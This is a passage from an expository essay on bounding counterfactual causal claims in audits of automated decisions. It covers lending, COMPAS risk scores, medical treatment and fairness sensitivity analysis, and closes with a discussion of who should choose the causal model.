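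Lally and colleagues defend monotonicity on the grounds that it respects what the observation shows about the process. But some ordinary mechanisms violate it. Suppose the three states are positions of a cart on a slope, and the hidden factor is the wind. From position 0, the weakest 30% of winds leave the cart where it is, the middle 40% push it to 1 and the strongest 30% push it to 2. From position 1, the weakest 40% let it roll back to 0 and the rest push it to 2. The cart moved from 0 to 1, so the wind was in the middle group. From position 1, a quarter of those winds would have let the cart roll back and three quarters would have pushed it to 2. This model matches every transition probability and satisfies stability in this case, but monotonicity excludes it because 0.75 is more than 0.6, the overall probability of moving from 1 to 2. More records of the cart's movements could not show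 that the model is right, but a wind gauge could.

The refused loan application shows how much the assumptions can matter.

| Assumption | Chance that the nationality changed the refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 |
| Stability | 0 to 1 |
| Stability and monotonicity | 0 to 0.6 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.23 |
| Counterfactual ordering | 0 |
| Inverse-CDF, in the order refer, refuse, approve | 1 |

Monotonicity rules out the last row, because approval was possible under the actual prompt and that row would raise its counterfactual chance from 0.6 to 1. But the lender's engineers could easily have installed that sampler, and their code would prove it. Assuming stability and monotonicity is therefore another choice of background explanation. These assumptions are weaker than a full model, since they usually leave a range of answers, but in the toy process they leave only one. Oberst and Sontag say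 that such assumptions "cannot be tested by data", and Lally and colleagues let users remove either or both where an expert considers them inappropriate.

Counterfactual ordering is a rival assumption from *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (Vlontzos, Kainz and Gilligan-Lee, 2021). It extends the idea that a risk factor for a disease never protects anyone to outcomes with several categories. If we rank refusal below referral and referral below approval, the altered nationality shifts the lender's answers upwards, so ordering implies that it never leads to a worse answer for anyone. Anyone the model would refuse under the altered prompt must then be someone it refuses under the actual one. Both groups make up 30% of applicants, so they are the same people. The assumption would therefore clear the lender of the charge that nationality caused this applicant's refusal,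 even though the altered nationality doubles the chance of approval. The paper leaves it to the analyst to decide whether the assumption is reasonable in a given field.

Such assumptions are harder to justify if some mechanisms remain random even when every cause is known. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) derives sharp bounds for that case, using structural assumptions designed for it.

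### How the bounds perform

Lally and colleagues tested their method on two versions of a grid-navigation task, a frozen-lake navigation task, a simulation of treatment for sepsis, and an aircraft-control task. They compared policies chosen for their worst-case performance with policies chosen using Gumbel-max. Widths in the table are averages over 20 observed paths and leave out transitions that the bounds rule out. Rewards are averages over 100 paths, each under the least favourable compatible model.

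| Task | Width without assumptions | Width with both | Worst-case reward, robust policy | Worst-case reward, Gumbel-max policy | Speed-up over Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, predictable | 0.100 | 0.082 | 346 | 304 | 215 times |
| Grid, unpredictable | 0.646 | 0.552 | −81 | −230 | 162 times |
| Sepsis | 0.140 | 0.138 | 1,660 | −85 | 4 times |
| Frozen lake | 0.359 | 0.307 | 37 | 3 | 251 times |
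| Aircraft | 0.190 | 0.180 | −99 | −221 | 11 times |

The two assumptions reduced the average width by 1% to 18%, far less than in the toy process, so an analyst could omit them on these tasks without widening the bounds much. But *A Counterfactual Analysis of the Dishonest Casino* (2024) found that bounds can often become much tighter under stability and a different monotonicity assumption, in which a better treatment never leads to a worse outcome.

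The robust policies necessarily have a better worst case than the Gumbel-max policies, because they maximise it. The size of the difference is more informative, and for sepsis it is large. Caution can also lower the average reward. On a sepsis path that had ended badly, the Gumbel-max policy had a higher average reward across sampled models, though neither policy reliably improved on what had happened. In the unpredictable grid, the robust policy kept to the original actions unless a change guaranteed a higher reward.

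The speed-up of 4 to 251 times comes from replacing repeated random sampling with formulas. Considering every compatible model was therefore faster on these tasks than assuming Gumbel-max.

### Limited data and the fewest changes

All these figures assume that the transition probabilities are known. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, October 2026) extends this work by estimating them from a limited number of recorded paths. Each transition probability gets a confidence interval, and the counterfactual bounds cover every process within those intervals and every causal model compatible with each process. If the intervals contain the true process with 90% confidence, the counterfactual bounds are valid with at least 90% confidence.

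In the predictable grid, an improved policy has a true average reward of 333. The table gives the average lower and upper bounds on the reward the policy would have earned on 100 observed paths.

| Paths used to learn the probabilities | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

Going from 10,000 paths to exact knowledge narrows the range from 215 points to 138. The remaining 138 points come from not knowing the causal model, and collecting more paths of the same kind won't remove them.

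The extension also addresses a question about responsibility: after a failure, how few actions would the system have had to change to get an acceptable result? The answer is the smallest k for which

max over policies that change at most k actions of (min over the admissible models of the expected total reward) ≥ λ,

where λ is the lowest acceptable reward. The algorithm works backwards from the last step and keeps track of how many changes remain.

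In one grid run, the agent walked into a fire. If only one action can be changed, the best policy changes the second action and moves the agent back towards the start. Most counterfactual paths then avoid the fire, but none reach the goal. If two actions can be changed, the best policy instead changes the action that led into the fire, and over 60% of paths reach the goal, even under an unfavourable model. So which action an investigator focuses on will depend on whether they ask how the agent could have avoided the fire or how it could have reached the goal.

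Gumbel-max often underestimated the number of changes needed, particularly in the predictable grid and the aircraft task. An investigator relying on it might report that a single different action would have been enough when, under other compatible models, it would not have been. The robust method can overestimate the number, because it sets a range for each transition separately and so allows some combinations that no single causal model could produce. Lally and colleagues describe their result as a robust analogue of an actual cause. Halpern's definition requires the outcome to change under the actual background values, whereas theirs requires an acceptable average result under every model. A change that meets their requirement might therefore still have failed in the actual case.

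In most of the tests, policies learned from data did almost as well as those built from exact probabilities. In the predictable grid, policies learned from 100,000 paths matched the worst-case reward of those built from exact probabilities, at 283, while the Gumbel-max policies scored 227. In the aircraft task, the learned policies scored −25, those built from exact probabilities −11 and the Gumbel-max policies −78. The calculation for each aircraft path took about 10 seconds, compared with 293 seconds for Gumbel-max.

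### Bounds on unfairness

The same approach can audit software for bias without assuming particular equations. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (October 2025), Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim examine COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. They search for causal graphs that fit the data and discard those that conflict with background knowledge. They then give the hidden factors enough possible values to represent any compatible model, sample thousands of models that fit the data, and compute a fairness measure in each.

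The gap between two groups can be split into three parts. The direct effect comes straight from the protected attribute, the indirect effect passes through the charge and the criminal record, and the spurious effect comes from factors associated with the attribute but not caused by it.

Black defendants were 25.4 percentage points more likely than others to score above 5 on COMPAS. In the graph for race, no causal path led from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects were zero by construction. The whole gap therefore counted as spurious, with an interval of 23.5 to 27.7 points, and COMPAS met Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness for race. Rho and colleagues argue that the spurious gap should still count as unfair, because a program can infer where defendants live and penalise them for it. They also warn that another method might produce a different graph.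 The interval does not include this uncertainty. If biased policing or sentencing gave Black defendants longer criminal records, the graph would need an arrow from race to the record, and COMPAS might no longer meet the definition.

For women, they estimated how the chance of a high score would change if the defendant had been a man.

| Woman's record | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Up to two prior charges, now charged with a misdemeanour | +8 to +47 |
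| Up to two prior charges, now charged with a felony | −6 to +31 |
| More than two prior charges, now charged with a misdemeanour | −36 to +7 |
| More than two prior charges, now charged with a felony | −41 to −2 |

The bounds establish the direction of the effect only in the first and last rows, and those two effects have opposite signs. The results for age depend on the measure. The direct effect of changing a defendant's age from under 30 to over 30 was between −23.5 and +0.1 points. But for defendants under 30 with more than two prior charges, the full counterfactual effect of the same change was between +3 and +37 points for those facing a misdemeanour charge and between +1 and +25 points for those facing a felony charge.

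These are 95% intervals, and the weight of each sampled model depends partly on a prior distribution that the researchers chose. Unlike the bounds from a full search, the intervals can therefore exclude models that fit the data. Rho and colleagues suggest using the lowest and highest sampled values to approximate the worst case.

### Reading a range against a threshold

Vlontzos and colleagues complain that a range covering every compatible model may be too wide to settle anything. The usual way to narrow the range is to exclude some of the models, which requires stronger assumptions. This trade-off is clearest for outcomes on a continuous scale. *Partial Counterfactual Identification of Continuous Outcomes with a Curvature Sensitivity Model* (Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) obtains informative ranges by limiting how sharply certain curves in the model can bend. Setting the limit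 to zero recovers existing methods that report a single number, which are precise because they make the strongest version of the assumption.

Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. Suppose the verdict requires a probability above some threshold.

- If the whole range is above the threshold, the verdict holds under every model the range covers.
- If the whole range is at or below it, the verdict fails under every such model.
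- If the range extends to both sides, the evidence and the stated assumptions do not decide the matter.

A range meets the "more likely than not" standard if all of it lies above 0.5, even if it is wide. The range of 0.6 to 1 in the example where the dosing software had a 25% complication rate meets the standard, but a range of 0.45 to 0.55 does not settle the question. Taking the midpoint would not settle it either, because the data do not make models in the middle of the range more likely than those at its ends.

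The threshold should depend on the verdict's consequences. If the probability that an AI adviser caused a death is between 0.35 and 0.8, a hospital that investigates every case above 0.2 should investigate this one. A court that requires more than 0.5 cannot find the adviser's maker liable on that range alone. It may have to dismiss the claim because the family bears the burden of proof, but that would not be a finding that the adviser was harmless.

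An analyst should first report the range the data alone allow, then add assumptions one at a time to show which, if any, produces a verdict. In the lender's case, stability and monotonicity together leave a range of 0 to 0.6, which still includes the threshold of 0.5. Counterfactual ordering reduces the range to the single value 0. The two sides would then have to argue about whether a nationality that improves most applicants' chances could ever have made the answer worse for one of them. The lender's sampling code would be better evidence on this than any general principle.

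## Sensitivity analysis and comparison of rival models

The full range of answers counts every compatible model equally, including some that no doctor or economist would believe. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst starts from one working model, departs from it by a stated amount, and finds how large the departure must be before the verdict changes. The sensitivity parameter is the number that measures this departure.

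*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) traces sensitivity analysis back to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer and describes its logic in four steps.

1. Suppose that a hidden factor affects the cause, the outcome or both, with a particular strength.
2. Hold that strength fixed and estimate the effect again.
3. Repeat this for a range of strengths, and find the one at which the conclusion changes.
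4. Ask an expert whether a hidden factor that strong is plausible.

Take the hospital software that sent sicker patients in sooner. An analyst who ignored severity concluded that two extra hours of waiting had cost a patient three days in hospital. Suppose he now allows for a hidden factor that shortens the wait by one hour per unit and changes the stay by s days per unit. With the same numbers as before, his estimate becomes 3 + s days. Severity has s = 1, which gives the true answer of four days. If the patient's claim requires a loss of at least two days, it fails only when s is below −1, so whatever got patients in sooner must also have shortened their stays. Severity does the opposite. Private insurance might do it, if insured patients get both faster admission and better care, and the hospital's lawyers would have to argue for something of that kind. (The spread of stays in the records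 limits s to about 1.7 in either direction, so no such factor could reduce the loss to zero.)

The analyst only needs to judge whether values of s below −1 are believable, which does not require a probability distribution for s. He does not try to estimate s, because the records cannot determine it.

### Varying the coupling

The same procedure works for the coupling. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, use the correlation ρ between a person's outcomes with and without treatment as the sensitivity parameter. If μ₀ and μ₁ are the recovery rates without and with treatment, the share of people whom the treatment harms is

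μ₀(1 − μ₁) − ρ√(μ₀(1 − μ₀)μ₁(1 − μ₁)).

In the trial where 50% of patients recovered untreated and 80% recovered under the AI system's advice, the share of patients harmed by the treatment is 0.10 − 0.20ρ. The recovery rates allow any ρ from −0.5 to 0.5. Dividing by the 20% of treated patients who die gives the chance that the treatment harmed a particular patient who died, which is 0.5 − ρ. Harm is therefore more likely than not only if ρ is negative. The patient's family has to argue that patients who would recover without the treatment tend to do worse with it than other patients do, while the hospital needs only some positive correlation.

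Wu and colleagues consider a positive correlation a mild assumption in medicine, because a patient's general health affects both outcomes. *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* (2026) reports that the correlation was always positive across more than 30 real datasets, and typically above 0.5. But nobody observes both outcomes for the same person, so estimating the correlation requires special data or further assumptions. *Cross-World Assumption and Refining Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects* (2025) defends a high correlation as a natural default where stable traits affect both outcomes similarly, but adds that it can weaken or reverse where hidden traits change how people respond to the treatment. Figures from one setting also may not carry over to another. For example, in the recovery trial, ρ cannot exceed 0.5 even if the treatment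 harms nobody.

Other conclusions hold over most of the range. Wu and colleagues describe the trial that led US regulators to approve the sepsis drug Xigris in 2001. About 31% of patients died within 28 days without the drug and 25% with it. By the formula, the share of all patients who would die with the drug but survive without it is 17% if ρ is 0 and 7% if ρ is 0.5, and it reaches zero only when ρ is 0.86. So unless the correlation was very high, the drug killed some people even though it reduced deaths overall. It is less clear whether the drug killed a particular treated patient who died, because the probability that it did falls below one half once ρ is above 0.24.

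For outcomes on a continuous scale, *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) uses a rank correlation from 0 to 1. At 1 everyone keeps their rank, and at 0 the ranks are independent. In between, a share of people equal to the correlation keep their ranks and the rest draw new ones. In De Lara's invented trial, the chance that the patient who scored 9 at dose 4 would have done worse at dose 6 is 0 when the correlation is 1, and 23% when it is 0. An analyst who tried every value would conclude that the higher dose would probably have helped her. But no value of the correlation represents rank reversal, which fits the trial just as well and implies that the higher dose would certainly have harmed her.

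With observational data, confounding creates uncertainty on top of the uncertainty about the coupling. In an example from *Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm Through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies* (2023), the harmed share is between 0 and 12% when calculated from the true interventional distributions. The range widens to 0 to 18% when an epidemiologist must instead judge how strongly a hidden factor affects the outcome.

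An analyst can also relax two assumptions at once. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (Qi and Xiong, 2026) studies simulated patients, which researchers use to try out treatments on a computer. In its simplest case, each of two treatments leads to one of three intermediate states of health with equal probability, and half of the patients in each state then have a bad outcome. Every table of results is the same for both treatments, yet switching from one to the other could harm anywhere from none of the patients to a third of them. It could harm a third if the states form a ring, switching always moves a patient one place round it, and every patient would do badly in one or two of the three states. Exactly one of the three possible moves then takes a patient from a good outcome to a bad one.

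The limit of one third rests on two assumptions: the hidden factors behind the two stages are independent, and a patient in a given state responds to later care in the same way whichever treatment came first. Let d measure the departure from independence, as the largest change it makes to the probability of any event. Let m be the greatest allowed probability that a patient's response in a given state differs between the treatments. Qi and Xiong prove that the highest possible harmed share is then

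min(1/2, 1/3 + (d + m)/2).

If d and m are both 0.05, switching could harm up to 38% of patients. Once d and m add up to 1/3, the limit is 50%, the same as if the simulator had no intermediate states.

### Testing a fair predictor against hidden confounding

Kilbertus and colleagues apply sensitivity analysis to counterfactual fairness. In their main example, a law school predicts applicants' first-year grades from their earlier grade average G and their admission test score L. A five-step test compares two models. Model A assumes that race affects both G and L, that G affects L, and that the background variables of G and L are independent. Model B has the same causal graph and equations of the same form, but a hidden factor gives the two background variables a correlation of p.

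1. Fit model A and calculate each student's background values, the parts of G and L that the model does not explain.
2. Train a predictor on those values alone. If model A is right, the predictor is counterfactually fair.
3. Choose a value of p, fit model B with p held fixed, and compute what each student's G and L would have been with a different race.
4. Put these counterfactual records through model A's equations, as the law school would, and apply the predictor.
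5. Average the squared differences between the actual and counterfactual predictions.

The result is zero if model A is right. The law school could raise p until the result became unacceptable and then ask experts whether such a strong correlation is plausible.

In data on US law students, the measured unfairness rose noticeably as soon as p moved away from 0, levelled off between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Negative correlations produced less unfairness than positive ones. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a small error in the model's specification caused the early jump. They attribute the late rise to numerical instability, because the covariance matrix is barely valid when p is close to 1.

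Another reason to doubt the curve is that p would not change the total effect of race in a purely linear model that fits the data exactly. Suppose one group averages 0.5 lower on G and 6 points lower on L. Every such model has to reproduce those gaps, so changing the race of a student in that group adds 0.5 to G and 6 to L whatever p is. p only affects how the 6 points divide between paths. If each extra grade point goes with 8 extra test points among students of the same race, and p is 0, then 4 of the 6 points pass through G and 2 come directly from race. If a hidden factor such as good schooling accounts for half of that association, 2 points pass through G and 4 come directly from race. p would therefore matter to an audit that exempted earlier grades, but not to an audit of the total effect. Some of the measured unfairness may come from the fitting procedure, which penalises large coefficients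 and so does not reproduce the gaps exactly.

The second test used a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service to predict overall health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation, with race as the protected attribute. With three background variables, setting every correlation to its maximum doesn't always give the worst case, because correlations constrain one another. If one variable has a correlation of 0.8 with each of two others, those two must also be correlated. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore searched for the worst combination by gradient ascent, which can stop at a local peak and so underestimate the worst case. The curve again rose early, levelled off and rose slightly at the end.

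In both tests, two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that ignored it, had higher unfairness scores than the fair predictor did at any level of confounding. This comparison is weaker than it looks because an ordinary predictor's score measured how far its predictions were from the fair predictor's, not how much they would change with a person's race.

Model B also uses the same coupling throughout, because it leaves each student's background values unchanged when race changes. Bob's record contains only his income, so there is no second background variable to correlate with the first. The tax authority's adjusted classifier would pass this test, even though it is unfair under the mirror model.

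### One predictor for several models

Russell and colleagues use the rival models to train the predictor. They do not require exact fairness in every possible model, because only a constant predictor could achieve it.

Suppose one model pairs each local with the immigrant at the same percentile of income. Another pairs each local with the immigrant one percentile higher, and the top percentile of locals with the bottom percentile of immigrants. Both models fit the data. A predictor that is fair under both has to treat immigrants in neighbouring percentiles alike, and therefore immigrants in all percentiles alike. Further models would rule out any differences within a percentile, leaving only a constant predictor.

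The second of these models is far-fetched, but Russell and colleagues note that two models can be enough even without a far-fetched one, if a model makes the counterpart's attributes partly random. If Bob's immigrant counterpart could have any income, even if some incomes are less likely than others, the prediction is certain to be the same for Bob and his counterpart only if it is the same for every income.

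They therefore relax the requirement. A predictor is (ε, δ)-approximately fair if, for every person, changing the protected attribute changes the prediction by at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Training minimises

average prediction error + λ × (average excess unfairness, summed over the models),

where a person's excess unfairness in a model is

max{0, |f(x) − f(x′)| − ε}.

f(x) is the prediction for the person and f(x′) is the prediction for the counterpart. Suppose a predictor gives Bob a 20% risk of fraud, his counterpart in the shifting model 28%, and his counterpart in the mirror model 45%. With ε = 0.1, the first gap of 0.08 adds no penalty and the second gap of 0.25 adds a penalty of 0.15. A larger λ gives these penalties more weight relative to prediction errors.

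Russell and colleagues tested the method on the law students and on the Florida court records behind the COMPAS debate, with two causal models for each. On the law school data, reducing ε reliably made predictions fairer and less accurate. On the court records, predictors with a small δ clearly beat a constant predictor, and their accuracy approached that of an unconstrained predictor as ε grew. A linear predictor matched a neural network once ε reached about 0.13 with δ at 0.5, but a δ of 0.5 lets the prediction change by more than ε half of the time. The experiments also enforced the condition for only 95% of people.

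Russell and colleagues reject the simpler approach of training a fair predictor for each model and averaging their predictions, because the average can be unfair in every model. In Bob's example, let d be the amount by which a person's income exceeds their group's average. In the shifting model, a predictor that outputs d is fair. In the mirror model, a fair predictor outputs d for locals and −d for immigrants. The average of the two is d for locals and 0 for immigrants. Bob's prediction would fall from 0.2 to 0 if he had been an immigrant, whichever model is true.

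The method starts from a list of models. A reviewer of Russell and colleagues' paper objected that algorithms for discovering causal graphs cannot supply these models, because even a correct graph leaves out the equations and the distribution of the background variables. Another reviewer asked how to weigh the models against each other. Two models may also be too few, because a predictor that is nearly fair in both may be very unfair in a third.

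### Letting the data propose the graphs

Valério and colleagues, who devised the example of Bob, generate a longer list automatically. They resample the training data with replacement, typically 100 times, run a causal discovery algorithm on each sample, and collect all the graphs that the algorithm cannot tell apart. The auditor can forbid particular arrows or impose an order on the variables, for example so that income cannot affect sex. For each graph, they fit linear equations, compute everyone's counterfactual record, and count the people who would receive a different decision. The spread of these counts across graphs gives an interval.

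Their simulated data have a protected attribute A and two other attributes, X₁ and X₂. The classifiers use only X₁ and X₂. The table shows the results for logistic regression when A changes from 0 to 1, with the share calculated among people who originally got the negative decision.

| Auditor's assumption | Average share who would switch | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.205 | 0 to 0.600 |
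| X₁ and X₂ do not affect A | 0.579 | 0.500 to 0.667 |
| A does not directly affect X₂ | 0.184 | 0 to 0.592 |
| A does not directly affect X₁ | 0.004 | 0 to 0.067 |

Without assumptions, the interval is too wide to support a verdict. The second assumption, which would be uncontroversial for an attribute such as sex, produces clear evidence of unfairness. Forbidding the arrow from A to X₁ produces almost equally clear evidence of fairness. A narrow interval therefore shows only that the graphs agree once the auditor has made an assumption, which the auditor still has to defend.

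Valério and colleagues then trained classifiers on the records of 6,150 Florida defendants to predict reoffending, without using race as an input. They assumed that race, age and sex come before the criminal record and the current charge, which left 352 graphs.

| Classifier | White defendants predicted not to reoffend: share who would switch if Black | Black defendants predicted to reoffend: share who would switch if white |
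|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42.2% (41.7 to 42.3) | 37.2% (36.7 to 37.3) |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8% (28.8 to 28.8) | 28.2% (28.2 to 28.2) |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% (24.5 to 29.1) | 39.1% (37.4 to 41.7) |

The intervals for gradient boosting are too narrow to see because nearly all the graphs produced the same result. The intervals leave out the sampling error from testing on only 1,230 defendants, which would be at least 2.5 percentage points either way for a share near 29%.

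Rho and colleagues reached a different verdict on race when they audited the COMPAS score itself, because their graph had no causal path from race to the score. The two audits examined different software, but both verdicts depend heavily on whether race can affect a criminal record, for example through policing. In Valério and colleagues' analysis of US census records, the same kind of assumption about causal order changed the result from no clear sign of unfairness to women to a confident finding of it.

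This method varies the graph but not the coupling. It assumes no hidden variables and gives every graph linear equations that carry each person's background values over unchanged. Bob's shifting and mirror models share one graph, so the audit would report the shifting model's answer for him and no uncertainty about his counterpart.

### Faults in the data

All these audits use equations estimated from records that may be wrong. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examine three common faults in *The Fragility of Fairness*. The recorded outcome may stand in for something else, as an arrest does for a crime. The sample may leave people out, as when a bank has repayment records only for people it lent to. The organisation's own policies may also affect the outcome. For example, a bank's interest rate can make repayment harder. All 14 standard datasets they studied had at least one of these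 faults, and about 60% had all three.

They trained 18 classifiers on each dataset to satisfy various measures of group fairness, and computed the worst case for each measure as the faults in the data grew. For a classifier trained on census data to equalise error rates between groups, the gap in error rates could reach its maximum possible value if up to 5% of the labels could be wrong and up to 5% of the population could be missing.

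Error rates are fragile because a few unrecorded outcomes can change them substantially. In a hypothetical group of 100 borrowers, the records showed 10 defaults and the software failed to predict 2 of them, or 20%. If 5 more borrowers defaulted without anyone recording it, and the software had rated them safe, it missed 7 of 15 defaults, or 47%. Demographic parity depends only on the software's decisions, so mislabelled outcomes do not affect it. It was the most robust measure in the experiments.

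Most of these measures compare groups rather than one person with a counterpart, but Fawkes and colleagues' advice applies to counterfactual audits too. When they analysed court records, they assumed that every recorded reoffence was real and that recording errors did not depend on a defendant's other characteristics. Under these assumptions, the rate at which a classifier missed reoffenders could take only one value, no matter how many offences had gone unrecorded. This precision comes entirely from the assumptions and is misleading if they are unrealistic, so analysts should always run an analysis with few assumptions first.

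### A finding that held over its whole grid

Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose that lenders commit to a causal graph before using a system. The lender marks each path from the protected attribute to the decision as allowed or forbidden, and every decision comes with a signed record tied to that graph. The causal harm rate is the share of applicants whose decision would change if the protected attribute changed and its effect passed only along forbidden paths. A rate above 5% counts as non-compliance.

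The test of the proposal used 10,000 simulated loan applicants, whose overall make-up matched figures from the Palestine Monetary Authority. The harm rate was 1.2% when the simulation added no gender bias and zero when gender acted only along allowed paths. It was 43% under direct discrimination and 39% when discrimination worked through age.

For direct discrimination, they added a hidden confounder with a strength of 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5 and re-estimated the rate at each strength. The lower end of the 95% interval never fell below about 21%, so the finding of non-compliance held at every strength. On 1,000 German credit records, with sex as the protected attribute, the estimated rate was 20.4% and the lower end stayed at or above 17.2%. The margins are comfortable, but a strength of 1.5 would mean little to a court until somebody compared it with the influence of a familiar factor, such as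 income.

Another of their experiments showed a much larger weakness. Omitting the direct arrow from gender to the decision lowered the harm rate from 43% to 1.2%, so the discriminating lender would have passed. Neither the grid nor the signed records could reveal this error, because the grid varies only the strength of the confounder and the records prove only which graph the lender committed to, not whether it is right. Adding a superfluous arrow changed the rate only to 44.5%, so an auditor who is unsure about an arrow should probably include it.

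Separating allowed from forbidden paths also requires an assumption that confounding grids don't test. The calculation combines the attributes a person would have under one gender with the decision they would get under the other, and no experiment that changed gender itself could produce that combination. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) shows how to vary this assumption in studies of repeated treatments. Its sensitivity functions specify the difference between two averages that the usual analysis assumes are equal, and setting the functions to zero gives the usual estimate.

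### Which flips each method would miss

| Method | What it varies | What it holds fixed | A verdict flip it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | The correlation between one person's two outcomes | The outcome rates with and without treatment | One due to hidden confounding in those rates |
| Qi and Xiong | Dependence between stages and mismatch in responses | The simulator's probabilities for each state and outcome | One due to errors in those probabilities |
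| Kilbertus and colleagues | Correlations between different attributes' background variables | The graph, and each person's background values when race changes | Bob's, when the mirror model replaces the shifting one |
| Russell and colleagues | The model, within a short list | The list | One that occurs only in an unlisted model |
| Valério and colleagues | The graph | Linear equations, the coupling and the absence of hidden variables | Bob's, or one due to a hidden common cause |
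| Fawkes and colleagues | Errors in labels, gaps in the sample and the organisation's policies | The graph of how these faults arise | One that changes a person's counterpart but no group rate |
| Kareem and Çeliktaş | The strength of one hidden confounder | The published graph and its forbidden paths | One due to a missing arrow from gender to the decision |

Combining methods would close some of these gaps. For example, an auditor could run Valério and colleagues' procedure and, for each graph, vary the correlation between a person's attributes in the two groups. But none of the methods varies the baseline, so none would have revealed the disagreement between Waymo and Koopman.

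### What a report of a verdict should disclose

Qi and Xiong propose a protocol for auditing patient simulators. The auditor states what information the audit uses, computes the range of possible harm, and shows how that range changes as the assumptions weaken. The auditor also says whether each limit is exact or merely safe, compares the results with those of simpler methods, and reports null results. Qi and Xiong report their own null results. In 120 configurations of EpiCare, a public simulator, they found almost no dependence between stages, and on a simulator of sepsis treatment their method gave no tighter limits than a simpler one.

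A report that a system was unfair, harmful or responsible needs a little more than this. It should give:

- the range that the evidence allows without further assumptions;
- the baseline, the graph and any exempted paths, with the reasons for choosing them;
- the coupling in plain words, such as "everyone keeps their rank";
- the values tried for each sensitivity parameter, and the value at which the verdict changes;
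- the kinds of uncertainty that each interval includes, such as sampling error or doubt about the graph;
- any rival model that gave the opposite verdict, and the reason for rejecting it.

The most important sensitivity analysis for Bob would take only a few lines. The original classifier flags incomes below 0.5, and he earns 0.9. Suppose his incomes as a local and as an immigrant are jointly normal, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. If the two incomes have any positive correlation, the chance that the classifier would have flagged him had he been an immigrant is below one half, but it falls below 5% only if the correlation exceeds about 0.64. We cannot measure that correlation from tax records. Skills that pay well in any group would raise it, and unrecognised foreign diplomas would lower it, so the report should also give Bob's occupation and whether he would have needed a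 diploma for it.

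## Who should choose the model

Whether the tax authority treated Bob fairly depends on how much of his income he would have kept had he been an immigrant, so someone has to choose an assumption about that. The authority, Bob and a court could each choose a different one. Who should decide depends on whether they disagree about facts, couplings or values.

### Facts, couplings and values

More data could settle some disagreements. The LPE Project's *Law, Liberation, and Causal Inference* describes a dispute among researchers over whether police records can reveal racial discrimination. One side argued that the usual methods give wrong estimates if bias affects whom the police stop. The other replied that the methods can still work if other features of the data happen to be favourable.

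An example with invented numbers illustrates the first camp's worry. Suppose the police stop 100 white drivers, all for dangerous driving, and use force on 20 of them. They also stop 200 Black drivers, 100 for dangerous driving and 100 for a broken tail light, and use force on 25 of the dangerous drivers and 5 of the others. If the records omit the reason for each stop, the police appear to use force less often on Black drivers (15% of stops) than on white drivers (20%). Yet among those stopped for dangerous driving, they used force on 25% of Black drivers and 20% of white drivers. This dispute is about facts, because a roadside camera could count the white drivers with broken tail lights whom the police let pass.

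Facts can also contradict an assumption that most causal models of fairness share. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) point out that these models usually treat the background variables as independent and assume that the protected attribute shares no causes with anything else. Together, these assumptions imply that if the men who applied to a law school had been born female, they would have looked, as a group, just like the women who applied. A randomised trial guarantees this kind of similarity between groups, but a law school has data only on the people who chose to apply. Suppose 10% of men and 5% of women apply. The assumption then holds among applicants only if, at every level of grades, being born female would have halved men's chance of applying. The paper shows that in many cases how people enter the data is enough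 to reject the assumption.

The error can be unfair to exceptional people. The paper describes an applicant with a disability that halves the study time of most people who have it. She got through college and the admission test anyway, so she would probably have been outstanding without the disability. But the usual model compares her with an average applicant who has no disability.

Disagreements about couplings are harder to resolve because, as De Lara showed, the analyst chooses this part of the model and data cannot test it. Nobody is an expert on couplings as such, but a labour economist may know which foreign diplomas employers recognise, and a doctor may know why some patients absorb more of a drug. Such knowledge makes some couplings more believable than others. If it does not settle the verdict, which side bears the remaining doubt is a legal question.

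Disagreements about values concern which causal paths are acceptable and which baseline a person is owed, and statisticians have no more authority on these questions than anyone else. Kareem and Çeliktaş asked two experts to draw the causal graph for their lending system and mark which arrows were admissible. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the experts' agreement was 0.81 on whether an arrow existed and 0.74 on whether it was admissible. The gap is small and there were only two experts, but even specialists in the same field did not fully agree on what a lender may take into account.

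### The candidates

| Who chooses | Best case for | Best case against |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the code, the training data and the sampler, and can replay the system | Will often be the defendant |
| Claimant | Knows facts that no record contains, such as whether Bob needed a diploma for his job | Gains from an unfavourable verdict, and seldom has access to the system |
| Expert panel | Can judge which mechanisms are plausible, and may have no stake in the case | Has no special authority on values, and may disagree even on facts |
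| Court | Hears both sides and has the authority to decide | Sees one case at a time, so two courts may accept different models of the same software |
| Regulator | Can set one baseline for everyone before anything goes wrong | May set it badly, and developers can tune their systems to pass |
| Affected people | Have to live with the choice of acceptable paths and baselines | Disagree among themselves, and cannot settle facts by voting |

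The work of choosing the model should be divided among these candidates. The developer and the claimant should supply evidence, and experts without a stake should judge which mechanisms fit that evidence. A legislature or regulator should fix the baseline and the acceptable paths in advance, after hearing from the people affected. For driverless cars near schools, these would include parents as well as passengers. A court can then apply those rules to the case and decide which side any remaining doubt counts against.

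This division of labour assumes that we can separate facts from values, which is fairly easy for a drug dose and much harder for race.

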